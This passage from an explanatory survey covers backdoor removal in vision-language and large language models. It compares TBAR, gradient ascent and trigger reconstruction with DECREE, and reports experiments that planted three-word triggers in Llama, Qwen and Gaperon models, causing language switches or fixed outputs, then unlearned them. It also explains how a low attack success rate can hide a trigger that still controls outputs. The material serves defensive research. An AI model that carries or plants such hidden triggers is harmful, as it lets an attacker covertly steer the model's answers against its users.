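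| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | 15.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | Not possible | 74% |

Gradient ascent did as well as TBAR when the defender knew the trigger, despite its poor results on small models. But it was harder to control, because one or two passes through the triggered examples removed the backdoor, while further passes often sharply reduced accuracy.

When the defender does not know the trigger, the tool DECREE can try to reconstruct it by searching for a small pattern that gives different images similar embeddings. TBAR worked better than gradient ascent with these imperfect copies. DECREE could not detect BadCLIP's trigger, so the defender would have nothing to subtract.

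As in the CleanCLIP tests on large models, the researchers added these backdoors by fine-tuning, not during pretraining.

### Large language models

Exact unlearning requires too much computation for large language models, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes, so developers must use approximate repairs. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that removing one known backdoor can also disable others the defender did not target.

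Researchers planted up to eight backdoors in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Some triggers made the model switch to French or German, while others changed the tone or capitalisation of its text or made it output a fixed sentence. Each backdoor took about 500 poisoned examples (1% of the added training text). To remove one, the researchers trained the model on about 200 passages (again 1%) in which the trigger appeared but the text continued normally.

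In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, teaching the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, while training on ordinary text for the same length of time did not. The fixed-sentence backdoors still worked nearly 100% of the time after the removal of every other kind. The researchers found that removing one backdoor also disabled another when removing either one changed the model's internal activations in much the same way.

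The effect also appeared for two backdoors that Gaperon had learned during its original pretraining. Bouger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling an attacker's as well. But all their triggers were odd groups of three words, so the models may have learned to ignore such groups, and an attacker could use a different kind of trigger.

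A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, note that gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises those of the other classes, without teaching the model to ignore the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model classify any film review containing it as positive. After gradient ascent, the same trigger might make the model classify those reviews as negative. The original attack would have a success rate of zero, but anyone who knew the trigger could still control the answer.

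Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same output, and form similar internal representations, with and without the trigger. In tests on text classifiers, this improved accuracy on inputs with the trigger and reduced such shifts compared with existing methods. The defender still has to know or reconstruct the trigger.
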